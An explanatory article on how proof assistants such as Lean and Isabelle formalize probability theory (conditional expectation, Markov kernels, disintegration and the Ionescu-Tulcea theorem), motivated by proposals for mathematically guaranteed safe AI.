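# Stochastic processes, martingales and Markov chains in proof assistants

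## What is a formal library of random processes, and why would a safety proof need one?

A stochastic process, or random process, is a family of random quantities indexed by time, such as the weather on successive days or the position of a diffusing particle. A formal library of random processes is a collection of definitions and theorems about such families, written in a proof assistant, which is a program that checks every step of a proof. Since about 2011, mathematicians and computer scientists have formalized much of the groundwork of modern probability in this way. Since 2025, their work has extended to Brownian motion, the standard model of continuous random movement, and to the Itô calculus, which adapts integration and the chain rule to such movement.

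AI safety researchers' interest in these libraries comes largely from a proposal that developers should provide a mathematical guarantee about a powerful AI system's effects on the world. Because the system's surroundings are rarely predictable, the guarantee would usually concern a probability, and its proof would use theorems about random processes.

### What a proof assistant checks

A user of the proof assistant Lean writes a theorem statement and then a proof, often with the help of tactics, which are small programs that search for steps or fill in routine ones. The tactics produce a fully explicit proof, which a separate program called the kernel checks. *Type Checking in Lean 4* defines the kernel as the minimum machinery for building expressions of Lean's logic and checking that they are correct. A faulty tactic, or a language model that writes bad proofs, cannot make a correct kernel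 accept a false theorem. Users who distrust a single kernel can run another. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents a complete second checker that runs between 20% and 50% slower than the original and can check the whole of Lean's main mathematical library.

Every proof starts from axioms, statements that the system accepts without proof. Ordinary Lean mathematics uses three: one treats statements that imply each other as equal, one is a form of the axiom of choice, and one concerns quotients. A user can write `sorry` in place of a proof to keep working while a gap remains. Lean turns each `sorry` into a use of a special axiom, `sorryAx`, which can prove anything, according to Lean's documentation. The editor shows a finished theorem's check marks even if an earlier theorem it depends on contains a `sorry`. The command `#print axioms` reveals the gap by listing every axiom that the theorem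 depends on, directly or through earlier theorems.

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes stricter checks for proofs from untrusted sources, including unreviewed proofs by AI systems. In the strictest check, the user writes the theorem statement in a trusted file, and a tool builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, replays it through the kernel and compares the proved statement with the trusted one. Even then, the user must assume that the logic is sound, the kernel and the tool work correctly, the sandbox is secure, and the trusted statement contains no mistakes.

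The kernel confirms that a proof establishes the statement as written, so it cannot detect a statement that differs from what the writer meant. Shum (2026), in *From Lecture Notes to Lean*, gives an example from the formalization of a probability textbook. Every function in Lean returns a value for every input, so the expectation of a function has a default value even when the integral does not exist. A first version of the textbook's variance formula compiled without the hypotheses that make the variance meaningful. Shum's project therefore reviews each statement against the textbook separately from the proof check. *A Formally Verified Library of Mathematical Finance in Lean 4* (2026) addresses the same problem by describing what each Lean statement asserts and noting where it differs from the textbook theorem of the same name.

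### The systems and their libraries

Three proof assistants matter most for random processes. Lean has Mathlib, a single community library that covers a large part of undergraduate mathematics and much beyond it. Isabelle/HOL has the Archive of Formal Proofs (AFP), a refereed collection of separate developments that build on Isabelle's own libraries. Rocq, formerly Coq, has several libraries, including *FormalML*, whose developers have announced proofs of the martingale convergence theorem and the optional stopping theorem. The systems use different logics, so using a theorem from one in another usually means formalizing it again.

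Mathlib's contributors agree on one definition of each concept and try to state theorems as generally as they can. For example, textbooks often state the strong law of large numbers for mutually independent random variables, but Mathlib's version, as Shum points out, requires only that each pair be independent. A package is a separate project that imports Mathlib and adds to it. Its developers can choose their own definitions and move faster, but they must keep up with changes in Lean and Mathlib. *Basic Probability Formalization in Lean*, a package listed in the Reservoir index, contains a proof about optimal decision policies. The same commit of the package builds on one release of Lean but fails on a slightly earlier release candidate.

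Packages can also depend on one another. In *Formalization of Brownian motion in Lean*, Degenne, Ledvinka and colleagues (2025) describe a repository outside Mathlib. In December 2025, they were still moving its contents into Mathlib. Coelho (2026), in *A Machine-Checked Itô Calculus for Brownian Motion*, builds on both Mathlib and that repository, and uses one fixed version of the repository so that later changes cannot break the proofs. Saying that Lean "has" a theorem can therefore mean that the theorem is in Mathlib, or in a package that compiled on a certain date. Anyone who wants to combine several results in one safety proof has to know which, since two packages may need incompatible versions of Mathlib.

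### The vocabulary of probability

Formal libraries build probability on measure theory, the general theory of size. A toy weather model from *Markov kernels in Mathlib's probability library* (Degenne, 2025) illustrates the theory's basic terms. The next day is good with probability 0.8 after a good day and 0.4 after a bad day. Suppose also that the first day is good with probability 0.5. Over two days there are four possible outcomes, GG, GB, BG and BB, which form a set Ω.

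A *sigma-algebra* on Ω is a collection of subsets that contains Ω and is closed under complements and countable unions. Its members, called events, are the sets that have a probability. The sixteen subsets of Ω together form a sigma-algebra. So do the four sets ∅, {GG, GB}, {BG, BB} and Ω, which are exactly the events that an observer can confirm or rule out after the first day. The theory uses sigma-algebras throughout to represent partial information in this way. They are also unavoidable because an uncountable set, such as an interval of real numbers, can have subsets to which no sensible notion of length applies.

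A *probability measure* P assigns each event a number between 0 and 1, with P(Ω) = 1, so that the probability of a union of countably many disjoint events is the sum of their probabilities. Here P(GG) = 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and likewise P(GB) = 0.1, P(BG) = 0.2 and P(BB) = 0.3.

A *random variable* is a function on Ω that respects the sigma-algebras, meaning that every question about its value corresponds to an event. Let N be the number of good days, so that N(GG) = 2, N(GB) = N(BG) = 1 and N(BB) = 0. N is a random variable if all sixteen subsets of Ω are events, but not if only the four first-day events are, because the set where N = 2 is {GG}, which also depends on the second day.

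The *law* of N is the probability measure that N induces on its values. Here it assigns 0.4 to 2, 0.3 to 1 and 0.3 to 0. The *expectation* of N is its average under P, the integral ∫ N dP, which here is 2 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.3 = 1.1. In Mathlib these are `P.map N` and `P[N]`, as the Lean community's *Basic probability in Mathlib* explains. Mathlib has no special type for random variables, so a theorem must include the measurability of N as a separate hypothesis.

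*Almost surely* means with probability 1. Let the weather run on for ever. The probability that the first n days are all bad is 0.5 × 0.6ⁿ⁻¹, which tends to zero, so a good day arrives almost surely. An endless run of bad days remains a possible outcome and has probability 0. (A probability measure on infinite sequences needs a construction of its own.)

A *stochastic process* is a family of random variables X_t on the same Ω, one for each time t. In Lean it is a function of two arguments, a time and an outcome. Fixing the time gives a random variable, and fixing the outcome gives a path, which is one complete history. The weather is a process in discrete time, with t = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Brownian motion is a process in continuous time, with a value for every real t ≥ 0. Its change from time s to time t has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance t − s. Continuous time is harder. Degenne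 and Ledvinka's group point out that some properties of a process depend only on its law, while others, such as having continuous paths, do not.

### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) asks for three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its environment. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces auditable evidence that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. For a warehouse robot, the model might describe how positions change in response to motor commands, and the specification might require the probability of hitting a person within a million steps to stay below some limit. The verifier would then supply a proof of that bound, which a proof assistant could check.

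A proof needs a world model to establish what a system's outputs cause, including any harm. Without one, it can only relate the outputs to the inputs. Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models by level. Level 0 has no model, level 1 uses a black-box simulator, level 3 uses a causal model audited by human experts, and level 4 uses a model formally verified as a sound abstraction of physical law. Level 5 also has no model, because the specification must hold in every possible world. The guarantee can be a proof that covers all inputs, a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation, or, in weaker cases, an estimate of such a bound that converges as computation increases.

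Such a model is usually stochastic because sensors are noisy, nobody knows the starting conditions exactly, and models learned from data typically predict distributions over what happens next. If a robot's position picks up Gaussian noise at every step, the robot has a positive chance of leaving any bounded region, so a proof can only bound the probability that it leaves. The Bayesian approach represents uncertainty about the model itself as a probability distribution over models. Where no credible probabilities exist (Knightian uncertainty), Dalrymple and colleagues suggest nondeterminism, in which the model lists a set of possible behaviours for, say, each human in the environment, and the verifier must establish the specification for all of them. Each behaviour may itself be random, so the proof must cover a whole family of stochastic processes.

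The case for this effort is that testing cannot rule out failures the testers did not find, and that deployed systems meet situations unlike the tests. An obvious objection is that the world is too complicated to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, that an AI system able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would itself show that accurate models are possible, and that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, which a world model makes explicit. The last point is fair, but an explicit assumption can still be false. By their own calculation, if a proof covers n steps and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the proof supports a probability of (1 − ε)ⁿ that the specification holds in reality. However rigorous the proof, if ε is one in ten thousand and n is ten thousand, that probability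 is about 0.37.

The proposal's most visible test is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which Dalrymple directed until Nora Ammann took over. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the programme was changing course because general-purpose AI models were improving so fast that it no longer needed to develop specialised ones to use its tools. Ammann's revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), moves the £18 million set aside for that work into tooling. She also thinks governments are less likely to agree in time to the original political aim of admitting powerful AI only through verified "gatekeepers". Applications now start with cybersecurity, and ARIA dropped a planned funding call for cyber-physical systems, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page. In January 2026, Dalrymple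 told *The Guardian* that a complete guarantee of reliability may not arrive in time, according to Storyboard18's *World running out of time for AI safety* (2026).

The mathematical part of the plan has fared better. Ammann's thesis still calls for models with stochastic and nondeterministic dynamics, specifications that bound the probability of harm, and certificates that include supermartingales, functions whose expected value does not increase as the process runs. Outside the programme, *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues for agents that learn world models open to formal analysis. The turn to cybersecurity probably reduces the immediate need for formalized probability, since much of a firewall's correctness does not involve randomness. The need would rise again with work on power grids and supply chains, which ARIA still names as later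 targets.

### Landmarks

Isabelle came first, and some of the early work carried over to Lean through people who contributed to both. Johannes Hölzl, who helped build Isabelle's measure theory, added the construction underlying Mathlib's treatment of random transitions in 2019. The years below are mostly publication years, so some results were formalized earlier than their dates suggest. Mathlib already contained the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem in 2025, before Marion (2026) gave the talk *Formalization of the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem in Mathlib*.

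| Year | System | Landmark |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Isabelle/HOL | Measure theory and Lebesgue integration |
| 2012 | Isabelle/HOL | Kolmogorov extension theorem |
| 2017 | Isabelle/HOL | Central limit theorem |
| 2022 | Rocq | A stochastic approximation theorem |
| 2023 | Lean | Martingales in discrete time |
| 2023 | Isabelle/HOL | Martingales in discrete and continuous time |
| 2025 | Lean | Ionescu-Tulcea theorem |
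| 2025 | Lean | Brownian motion |
| 2026 | Lean | Itô integral and Itô's formula |

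## How do the libraries define conditional expectation and random transitions?

Most theorems about random processes concern what will happen next, given what has happened so far. Formal libraries express this with conditional expectations and Markov kernels. A conditional expectation gives the average of a quantity given partial information, and a Markov kernel gives a probability distribution for each state a system might be in. Lean and Isabelle have both, and the disintegration theorem connects the two concepts.

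### Conditional expectation

Suppose an observer learns only whether the roll of a fair die is even. The expected roll is then 4 if it is even (the average of 2, 4 and 6) and 3 if it is odd. The conditional expectation of the roll given this information is the function that equals 4 on even outcomes and 3 on odd ones. It is a random variable because its value depends on the roll.

This calculation divides by the probability of what the observer saw, which is impossible if that probability is zero. An exact reading of a continuous quantity, such as a temperature, usually has probability zero, so the general definition avoids division. Let f be an integrable function, and let ℬ be a smaller sigma-algebra inside the full one, containing the events that the observer can confirm or rule out. An integrable function g is a conditional expectation of f given ℬ if it has two properties:

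1. g is measurable with respect to ℬ, so its value depends only on what the observer knows.
2. For every event s in ℬ, ∫ₛ g dP = ∫ₛ f dP.

For the die, the integrals of the roll and of g over the even outcomes are both 2, since (2 + 4 + 6)/6 = 2 and 4 × ½ = 2. Over the odd outcomes both integrals are 1.5. The roll itself has the second property but not the first, because parity does not determine its value. The constant 3.5 has the first property, but its integral over the even outcomes is 1.75 instead of 2, so it fails the second.

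The two properties determine g only almost surely, because changing g on an event of ℬ with probability 0 leaves every integral unchanged. No non-empty event has probability 0 for the die, but for a continuous quantity there are infinitely many versions of g. Libraries therefore state most equations between conditional expectations as almost-sure equations. One of these is the tower property. Averaging over fine information and then over coarser information gives the same result as averaging over the coarser information directly. For example, an observer who forgets the parity of the die averages 4 and 3 and gets 3.5, which is the average of all six faces.

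Keskin (2023), in *On the Formalization of Martingales*, derives the uniqueness of conditional expectation in Isabelle from an averaging theorem. If the average of a function over every set of finite, non-zero measure lies in a closed set S, then the function's values lie in S almost everywhere. For any ball that does not meet S, the outcomes that the function sends into the ball have measure zero, because otherwise the function's average over them would lie in the ball, and so outside S. Countably many such balls cover everything outside S. The difference between two conditional expectations of the same function integrates to zero over every event in ℬ, so the theorem with S = {0} implies that they are equal almost everywhere.

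### Two constructions

A definition by properties requires a proof that an object with those properties exists. Both libraries include this proof for functions with values in a Banach space, a vector space with a notion of length in which every Cauchy sequence converges. The real numbers and ordinary three-dimensional space are examples.

*A Formalization of Doob's Martingale Convergence Theorems in mathlib* (Ying and Degenne, 2023) first defines conditional expectation on L², the space of functions whose square has a finite integral. Functions in L² can be perpendicular to each other, and the ℬ-measurable ones form a subspace. The conditional expectation of a function in L² is its perpendicular projection onto that subspace. The difference between the function and its projection is perpendicular to every function in the subspace, including the indicator of each event s in ℬ (the function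 that is 1 on s and 0 elsewhere). This difference therefore integrates to zero over s, which is the second property. For the die, the subspace contains the functions that are constant on the even outcomes and constant on the odd ones, and the closest such function to the roll is 4 on the even outcomes and 3 on the odd ones. Mathlib already had orthogonal projections, so this step took only a few lines.

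Many integrable functions lie outside L², and a general Banach space has no notion of perpendicular. Ying and Degenne therefore use the projection only for indicators of sets with finite measure, and extend the result in stages:

1. For a set s and a vector x, let T(s, x) be the conditional expectation of the function that equals x on s and 0 elsewhere.
2. Extend T by linearity to simple functions, which take finitely many values.
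3. Show that the size of T(s, x) is at most a constant times the measure of s times the length of x. This makes the extended map continuous.
4. Extend by continuity to all integrable functions, which are limits of integrable simple functions.

The same extension, started from T(s, x) = μ(s)·x, gives the Bochner integral, the standard integral for vector-valued functions. Ying and Degenne rewrote the existing integral code to share this step, and many proofs about integrals then carried over to conditional expectations.

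Keskin's Isabelle version first defines a predicate, `has_cond_exp`, that holds when g has the required properties. The function `cond_exp` then uses a choice operator to pick any g that satisfies the predicate. This order let Keskin prove that `cond_exp` is measurable and integrable before proving that a conditional expectation exists. The existence proof starts from Sébastien Gouëzel's earlier Isabelle formalization for real-valued functions, which covers indicators, and extends it by linearity to simple functions. A general f is the limit of simple functions sₙ whose norms are at most twice that of f. The sₙ get close to one another on average, and conditional expectation cannot increase the average distance between two functions, so their conditional expectations also get close to one another. Some subsequence of these converges almost everywhere, and Keskin shows that its limit has both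 required properties.

Isabelle's Bochner integral requires the Banach space to have a countable dense subset, so Keskin's work has the same restriction. Mathlib avoids it by using strongly measurable functions, which are defined as limits of simple functions. The difference does not matter for quantities with values in ℝᵈ.

Both libraries require the measure to be sigma-finite on ℬ, meaning that countably many events in ℬ with finite measure cover the whole space. Probability measures always meet this condition. Keskin explains why it is needed with an example in which the total measure is infinite and ℬ contains only the empty set and the whole space. A ℬ-measurable function is then constant, and the only integrable constant is 0.

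### When the hypotheses fail

Like the ordinary expectation, the conditional expectation of a function f given a sigma-algebra ℬ needs a default value where it is undefined. Isabelle returns the zero function if no conditional expectation exists. Mathlib, as Ying and Degenne describe it, returns the zero function if ℬ is not contained in the full sigma-algebra, if the measure is not sigma-finite on ℬ, or if f is not integrable. Otherwise, if f is already ℬ-measurable, Mathlib returns f itself rather than some function almost surely equal to it, so users can replace the conditional expectation with f.

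This lets users write μ[f | ℬ], in Mathlib's notation, without attaching three proofs each time. The hypotheses appear instead in the theorems that need them, and some theorems need fewer. For example, Keskin's lemma that a non-negative function has a non-negative integral requires only measurability, because a non-integrable function has integral 0 by default.

With this definition, some true statements are misleading. Suppose that a loss equals 2ⁿ with probability 2⁻ⁿ for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Its expectation is infinite, so both libraries give it a conditional expectation of 0 whatever the observer knows. A correct proof could then show that the conditional expected loss is at most 1, so a reader of such a bound has to check that the loss is integrable.

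### Markov kernels

In the earlier weather model, a good day follows a good day with probability 0.8 and a bad day with probability 0.4. A kernel generalizes this rule by assigning to each point x of a space X a measure κ(x) on a space Y. For every measurable set B in Y, the number κ(x)(B) must depend measurably on x so that it can be integrated over x.

Mathlib's `Kernel` structure has two fields, as Degenne describes. `toFun` is the function from X to measures on Y, and `measurable'` is a proof that the function is measurable. Three further properties classify kernels:

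| Class | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Markov | Every κ(x) is a probability measure |
| Finite | One finite bound holds for the total mass of κ(x) at every x |
| S-finite | κ is a sum of countably many finite kernels |

The definition of a finite kernel puts a single finite bound on the total mass of all its measures, so that combining two finite kernels gives another. Without it, one kernel could pick n with probability 2⁻ⁿ and the next could assign n a measure of total mass 4ⁿ. Each measure is finite, but the combined mass is the sum of 2ⁿ over all n, which is infinite.

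*Composition* takes two random steps in sequence and keeps only the final state. For κ from X to Y and η from Y to Z, the probability of landing in B from x is the integral of η(y)(B) over y with respect to κ(x). If today is good, the day after tomorrow is good with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72.

The *composition-product*, written κ ⊗ₖ η, keeps the intermediate state. Here η may depend on both x and y, and the result is the joint law of y and z given x. Its defining formula, for every non-negative measurable f, is

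∫ f(y, z) d(κ ⊗ₖ η)(x) = ∫ ( ∫ f(y, z) dη(x, y) ) dκ(x),

where the inner integral runs over z and the outer one over y. If today is good, the next two days are GG with probability 0.64, GB with 0.16, BG with 0.08 and BB with 0.12. Let f count the good days. The left side is 2 × 0.64 + 0.16 + 0.08 = 1.52. On the right, the inner integral is 1.8 after a good day and 0.4 after a bad one, and 0.8 × 1.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 is also 1.52.

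Degenne first made the composition-product the basic operation and obtained composition by discarding the intermediate value y. Degenne later reversed the order because composition is defined for all kernels, while the composition-product is only defined for s-finite ones. Mathlib now builds the composition-product from composition, a kernel that copies its input, and an operation that runs two kernels side by side. This last operation returns 0 by default if either kernel is not s-finite.

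The composition-product of kernels is associative, but this is awkward to state in Lean. Suppose κ produces x from t, η produces y from t and x, and ξ produces z from t, x and y. To form (κ ⊗ₖ η) ⊗ₖ ξ, ξ must take inputs of the form (t, (x, y)), but to form κ ⊗ₖ (η ⊗ₖ ξ), it must take inputs of the form ((t, x), y). Both are triples on paper, but they have different types in Lean, so a function that accepts one does not accept the other. The outputs differ in the same way, as ((x, y), z) and (x, (y, z)). A correct statement therefore has to include functions that move the brackets. The difficulty grows with the number of steps, and it was a major obstacle in the Lean proof that gives a law to infinitely many steps.

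### The Giry monad in Isabelle

Isabelle's users usually describe random steps with the Giry monad. A monad is a pattern from functional programming for chaining computations, which in this case have random results. The probability measures on a space X form a measurable space, with the smallest sigma-algebra that makes μ(A) a measurable function of μ for every event A. *A Convenient Category for Higher-Order Probability Theory* (2017) notes that a measurable function from X into the space of probability measures on Y is equivalent to a probability kernel from X to Y.

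The monad has two operations. `return` x is the measure that puts all its probability on x. `bind` draws x from a measure μ and then draws from f(x), so the probability of an event S is ∫ f(x)(S) dμ(x). Two days of weather after a good day are written `do {x ← K good; y ← K x; return (x, y)}`, where `K` is the transition rule, and the result is the joint law computed above. *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2022) uses this notation for decision problems and credits the Isabelle formalization of the monad to Eberl, Hölzl and Nipkow in 2015. According to *Formalization of Rényi Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL* (2026), by October 2026 Isabelle's standard library also had a proof that the monad is commutative, so the order of two draws does not matter if neither depends on the other.

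The systems store the sigma-algebra in different places. An Isabelle value of type `'a measure` contains a set, a sigma-algebra and a measure, so the type of f does not determine which sigma-algebra the measures f(x) use. *A Verified Compiler for Probability Density Functions* (2017) explains that `bind` therefore picks an arbitrary point x of the space and takes the sigma-algebra from f(x). If f is measurable, every choice of x gives the same sigma-algebra. Lean normally attaches one sigma-algebra to each type, so `bind` does not need this step. Conditional expectation, however, involves two sigma-algebras on one space. Isabelle treats the second as an ordinary value, whereas Degenne found it easy to confuse the two while writing Lean proofs.

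Mathlib also has the Giry monad, and defines the composition of a measure and a kernel as the monad's `bind`. *A Formal Proof of PAC Learnability for Decision Stumps* (2019), an early Lean project that used the monad, notes that its laws hold only for measurable functions. Unlike a plain function, a `Kernel` always includes a proof that it is measurable. Developers who need only distributions on finitely many points can avoid the issue. *CertRL* (2020), a Rocq development about reinforcement learning, uses a finite version of the monad in place of a matrix of transition probabilities. Chaining its steps gives the Chapman–Kolmogorov formula, which was used to calculate the 0.72 above.

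### Disintegration

The composition-product builds a joint law from a first stage and a rule for the second. Disintegration means starting with a joint law ρ of y and z and looking for a kernel η such that ρ is the composition-product of the law of y with η. In the original two-day example, GG has probability 0.4, BG has 0.2 and each first-day state has 0.5. Division recovers the transition rule, in which the probability of G on the second day is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 after G and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 after B.

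If y is continuous, each of its values has probability 0, so we can't divide by that probability. Conditional expectation still gives a probability for each event about z, but it is defined only outside a set of outcomes with probability 0, and this set can differ between events. According to Mathlib's *Regular conditional probability distribution*, this can prevent the separate probabilities from forming a measure. An uncountable union of sets with probability 0 can have positive probability.

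Mathlib's disintegration theorem, which Degenne formalized, covers a finite kernel from X to Y × Z. It requires Z to be a standard Borel space, which means that its measurable sets are generated by a topology that has a countable dense subset and comes from a complete metric. Degenne remarks that most spaces in applied mathematics are standard Borel. The theorem also requires either X to be countable or the sigma-algebra of Y to be generated by countably many sets. It yields a conditional kernel that is Markov and unique almost everywhere.

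The proof uses both conditions. Every standard Borel space embeds measurably in the real line, so it is enough to treat real z. A distribution on the line is determined by the probabilities that z ≤ q for rational q, and since the rationals are countable, the union of their exceptional sets still has probability 0. If the sigma-algebra of Y came from a finite partition, one could find each of these probabilities given x and y by dividing the probability that y lies in its cell and z ≤ q by the probability of the cell. A countably generated sigma-algebra gives a sequence of finer and finer finite partitions, each with its own ratio. For fixed x, the ratios form a martingale in y, so they converge for almost every y by the convergence theorem that Ying and Degenne formalized. Their upper limit is jointly measurable in x and y, as a kernel requires.

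Hirata's *Disintegration Theorem* (2023) proves a version in Isabelle. It covers a single joint measure rather than a family indexed by x, as Mathlib's theorem does, but it allows that measure to be sigma-finite, while Mathlib requires finite measures.

Mathlib defines several notions through disintegration. The conditional distribution of Y given X, `condDistrib`, is the kernel obtained by disintegrating their joint law. The kernel `condExpKernel` assigns to each outcome a probability measure on the whole space, conditional on the information in ℬ. For the die, it assigns to every even outcome the measure that gives 2, 4 and 6 probability ⅓ each. Integrating a function against these measures gives its conditional expectation almost everywhere, so users can work with true measures instead of functions with exceptional sets.

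To define a posterior, the Bayesian's updated belief about an unknown parameter, one takes a prior μ on the parameter and a kernel κ from parameters to data, forms their joint law, swaps the two coordinates, and disintegrates. In the weather model, if the second day is good, the first was good with probability 0.4/(0.4 + 0.2) = ⅔. Degenne checked the definition by proving Bayes' theorem, which describes the posterior as the prior multiplied by a density. The theorem assumes that, for almost every parameter x, κ(x) gives probability 0 to every event that has probability 0 under the overall law of the data. This assumption fails if the parameter is uniform on an interval and the data determine it exactly. The posterior then puts all its probability on one point and has no density with respect to the prior.

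### One definition of independence

Two random variables X and Y are independent if P(X ∈ A and Y ∈ B) = P(X ∈ A) · P(Y ∈ B) for all measurable sets A and B. They are conditionally independent given ℬ if the same equation holds almost surely for conditional probabilities given ℬ. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.9 or 0.1, each equally likely, and someone tosses it twice. The tosses are conditionally independent given the bias, so the probability of two heads is 0.9² = 0.81 in one case and 0.1² = 0.01 in the other. The tosses are not independent if the bias is unknown, because the probability of two heads is then (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41, while each toss has probability 0.5 of heads and 0.5² = 0.25.

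Textbooks usually develop the two notions separately. Degenne introduced one that covers both, using a kernel κ from a space T to Ω and a measure μ on T. It requires that, for all A and B and for μ-almost every t,

κ(t)(X ∈ A and Y ∈ B) = κ(t)(X ∈ A) · κ(t)(Y ∈ B).

For the coin, t is the bias and κ(t) is the law of the two tosses. If T has a single point and κ sends it to P, the equation is ordinary independence. If T is Ω with the sigma-algebra ℬ, μ is P restricted to ℬ, and κ is `condExpKernel`, the equation is conditional independence. Mathlib's contributors prove each lemma once, for kernels, then derive each special case in one line. Degenne took the same approach to defining sub-Gaussian variables, which appear in bounds on rare deviations.

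The shared definition relies on `condExpKernel`, which exists in Mathlib only when Ω is standard Borel. Mathlib therefore defines conditional independence only on such spaces, although the textbook definition makes sense on any space. Degenne accepts this restriction because people mostly use conditional independence to reason about conditional distributions, which need similar assumptions anyway, but is open to changing the definition if someone needs more general spaces.

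## How does an infinite random trajectory get a probability law?

A Markov kernel describes one random step, and composition-products combine any finite number of steps into a joint law. But many questions about a process, such as whether a robot ever hits someone, concern infinitely many steps. Answering them requires a probability measure on whole paths, called a trajectory measure. The Ionescu-Tulcea theorem builds this measure from kernels, and the Kolmogorov extension theorem builds it from the joint laws at finitely many times.

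### Why the step rules are not enough

Pfaffelhuber (2024), in *Measure Theory for Probabilists*, introduces the problem with an infinite sequence of fair coin tosses. Any particular sequence has probability at most 2⁻ⁿ for every n, so its probability is 0. For two days of weather, adding up the probabilities of an event's outcomes gives the probability of the event, but here every term in the sum would be 0.

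The step rules give a probability to every event that depends on finitely many steps, which is called a *cylinder*. "The first three tosses are heads" is a cylinder with probability ⅛. "Heads comes up eventually" is not a cylinder, because no fixed number of tosses can rule it out. It is a countable union of the cylinders "the first head is on toss n", so its probability should be ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1. This sum assumes countable additivity, but the step rules directly give additivity only for finitely many disjoint cylinders.

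Finite additivity does not imply countable additivity. For example, the function that gives every finite set of natural numbers the value 0, and every set with a finite complement the value 1, is finitely additive. But the sets {n, n + 1, n + 2, …} all have the value 1, and they shrink to the empty set as n grows. Under a probability measure, their values would have to tend to 0, so no measure extends this function. To construct a trajectory measure, one therefore has to prove that the probabilities of cylinder sets tend to 0 whenever the sets shrink to the empty set.

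### The Ionescu-Tulcea theorem

Let X₀, X₁, X₂, … be measurable spaces. For each n, let κₙ be a Markov kernel from X₀ × … × Xₙ to Xₙ₊₁, which takes the history up to time n and gives the distribution of the next state. Then there is a unique Markov kernel ξ from X₀ to X₁ × X₂ × … such that, for every n ≥ 1, the first n steps under ξ have the law κ₀ ⊗ₖ … ⊗ₖ κₙ₋₁.

The spaces don't need a topology, and the next state may depend on the entire history. A Markov chain is the special case in which all the spaces are the same and κₙ depends only on the latest state.

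*A Formalization of the Ionescu-Tulcea Theorem in Mathlib* (Marion, 2025) follows a standard textbook proof. For a fixed starting state x₀ and a cylinder A that depends only on the first n steps, P(A) is defined as the probability of A under κ₀ ⊗ₖ … ⊗ₖ κₙ₋₁. Treating A as an event about the first n + 5 steps gives the same value because the extra kernels have total mass 1.

Countable additivity follows if P(Aₙ) tends to 0 whenever cylinders A₁ ⊇ A₂ ⊇ … have an empty intersection. Suppose instead that P(Aₙ) ≥ ε > 0 for every n. Let fₙ(x₁) be the probability of Aₙ if the first step leads to x₁. The average of fₙ over x₁ is P(Aₙ), which is at least ε. As n grows, fₙ decreases to a limit g, and by the dominated convergence theorem the average of g is also at least ε. Some x₁ therefore has g(x₁) ≥ ε, so fₙ(x₁) ≥ ε for every n. Repeating the argument from x₁ gives an x₂, then an x₃, and so on.

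Each Aₙ depends on finitely many steps, so its conditional probability given those steps of the resulting path is 1 if the path is in Aₙ and 0 if it is not. This probability is at least ε, so it must be 1. The path therefore lies in every Aₙ, which contradicts the assumption that their intersection is empty.

Carathéodory's extension theorem then extends P to a measure. Degenne and colleagues describe the Lean version. Each countable family of cylinders that covers a set of paths A has a total probability, and μ(A) is the infimum of these totals. A set A is measurable if μ(B) = μ(B ∩ A) + μ(B ∖ A) for every set B. The measurable sets form a sigma-algebra that contains every cylinder, and μ is a measure on it. For example, the endless run of bad days in the weather model has probability 0 under μ, because it lies in cylinders of arbitrarily small probability.

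### Dependent products in Lean

In Lean, a path in X₀ × X₁ × … is a dependent function, whose value at n has a type, `X n`, that depends on n. A value of type `X (1 + n)` does not automatically count as a value of type `X (n + 1)`, although the two numbers are equal. The composition-product adds the bracketing problem described earlier.

Marion avoids most of these problems by changing what the kernels output. A textbook kernel takes the history up to time a and outputs only the new steps, up to time b. Marion's kernel η(a, b) outputs the whole history up to time b, including the part it received. If b ≤ a, it simply cuts the history short. The output of η(a, b) then has exactly the type that η(b, c) takes as input, so ordinary composition works:

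η(b, c) ∘ η(a, b) = η(a, c) whenever a ≤ b ≤ c.

The definition of η, which Mathlib calls `partialTraj`, still contains functions that move brackets, but users do not have to handle them. Marion made a similar change to the proof of countable additivity. The textbook proof fixes the first few states and considers sets of the remaining paths. These paths start at time 1, then time 2, and so on, so their type changes each time. Marion instead integrates functions of the whole path, so the type stays the same.

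The final kernel, `traj κ a`, takes a history up to time a and gives the law of the whole path. By April 2026, Mathlib's *Ionescu-Tulcea theorem* also included `trajMeasure`, which starts from a probability distribution on X₀ instead of a fixed history.

Marion also proved that, if f is an integrable function of the path, its conditional expectation given the history up to time b is almost surely the integral of f under `traj κ b`, started from that history. On paper, the proof uses the claim that a path started from a history x almost surely begins with x, which cannot be proved in Lean for arbitrary measurable spaces. For example, suppose X₀ has two points and its only events are the empty set and the whole space. The set of paths that start at the wrong point is then not an event, and Mathlib gives it measure 1 because the only event that contains it is the whole path space. Marion instead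 proved that the history and the whole path together have the expected joint law, which is enough to compute integrals of measurable functions.

Hölzl had already proved the theorem in Isabelle, whose change log records it on 7 October 2015. Isabelle has no dependent types, so these problems did not arise. *Markov Processes in Isabelle/HOL* (Hölzl, 2017) reports a proof of about 340 lines. Hölzl's version allows a different measurable space at each time, provided that the points of all the spaces have the same Isabelle type. It is therefore slightly more general than Marion suggests in describing it as limited to a single space repeated at every time.

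### Infinite product measures

If no κₙ depends on the history, the states are independent and the trajectory measure is an infinite product of probability measures. The law of infinitely many coin tosses is an example.

Marion extends this to any family of probability spaces, even an uncountable one. Each cylinder depends on finitely many coordinates, so a sequence of cylinders depends on countably many. By the countable case, the probabilities of the cylinders tend to 0 if the cylinders shrink to the empty set, and Carathéodory's theorem applies as before. Marion found that the most annoying part was proving that η(a, b) reduces to an ordinary finite product when the kernels are constant, which looks obvious on paper.

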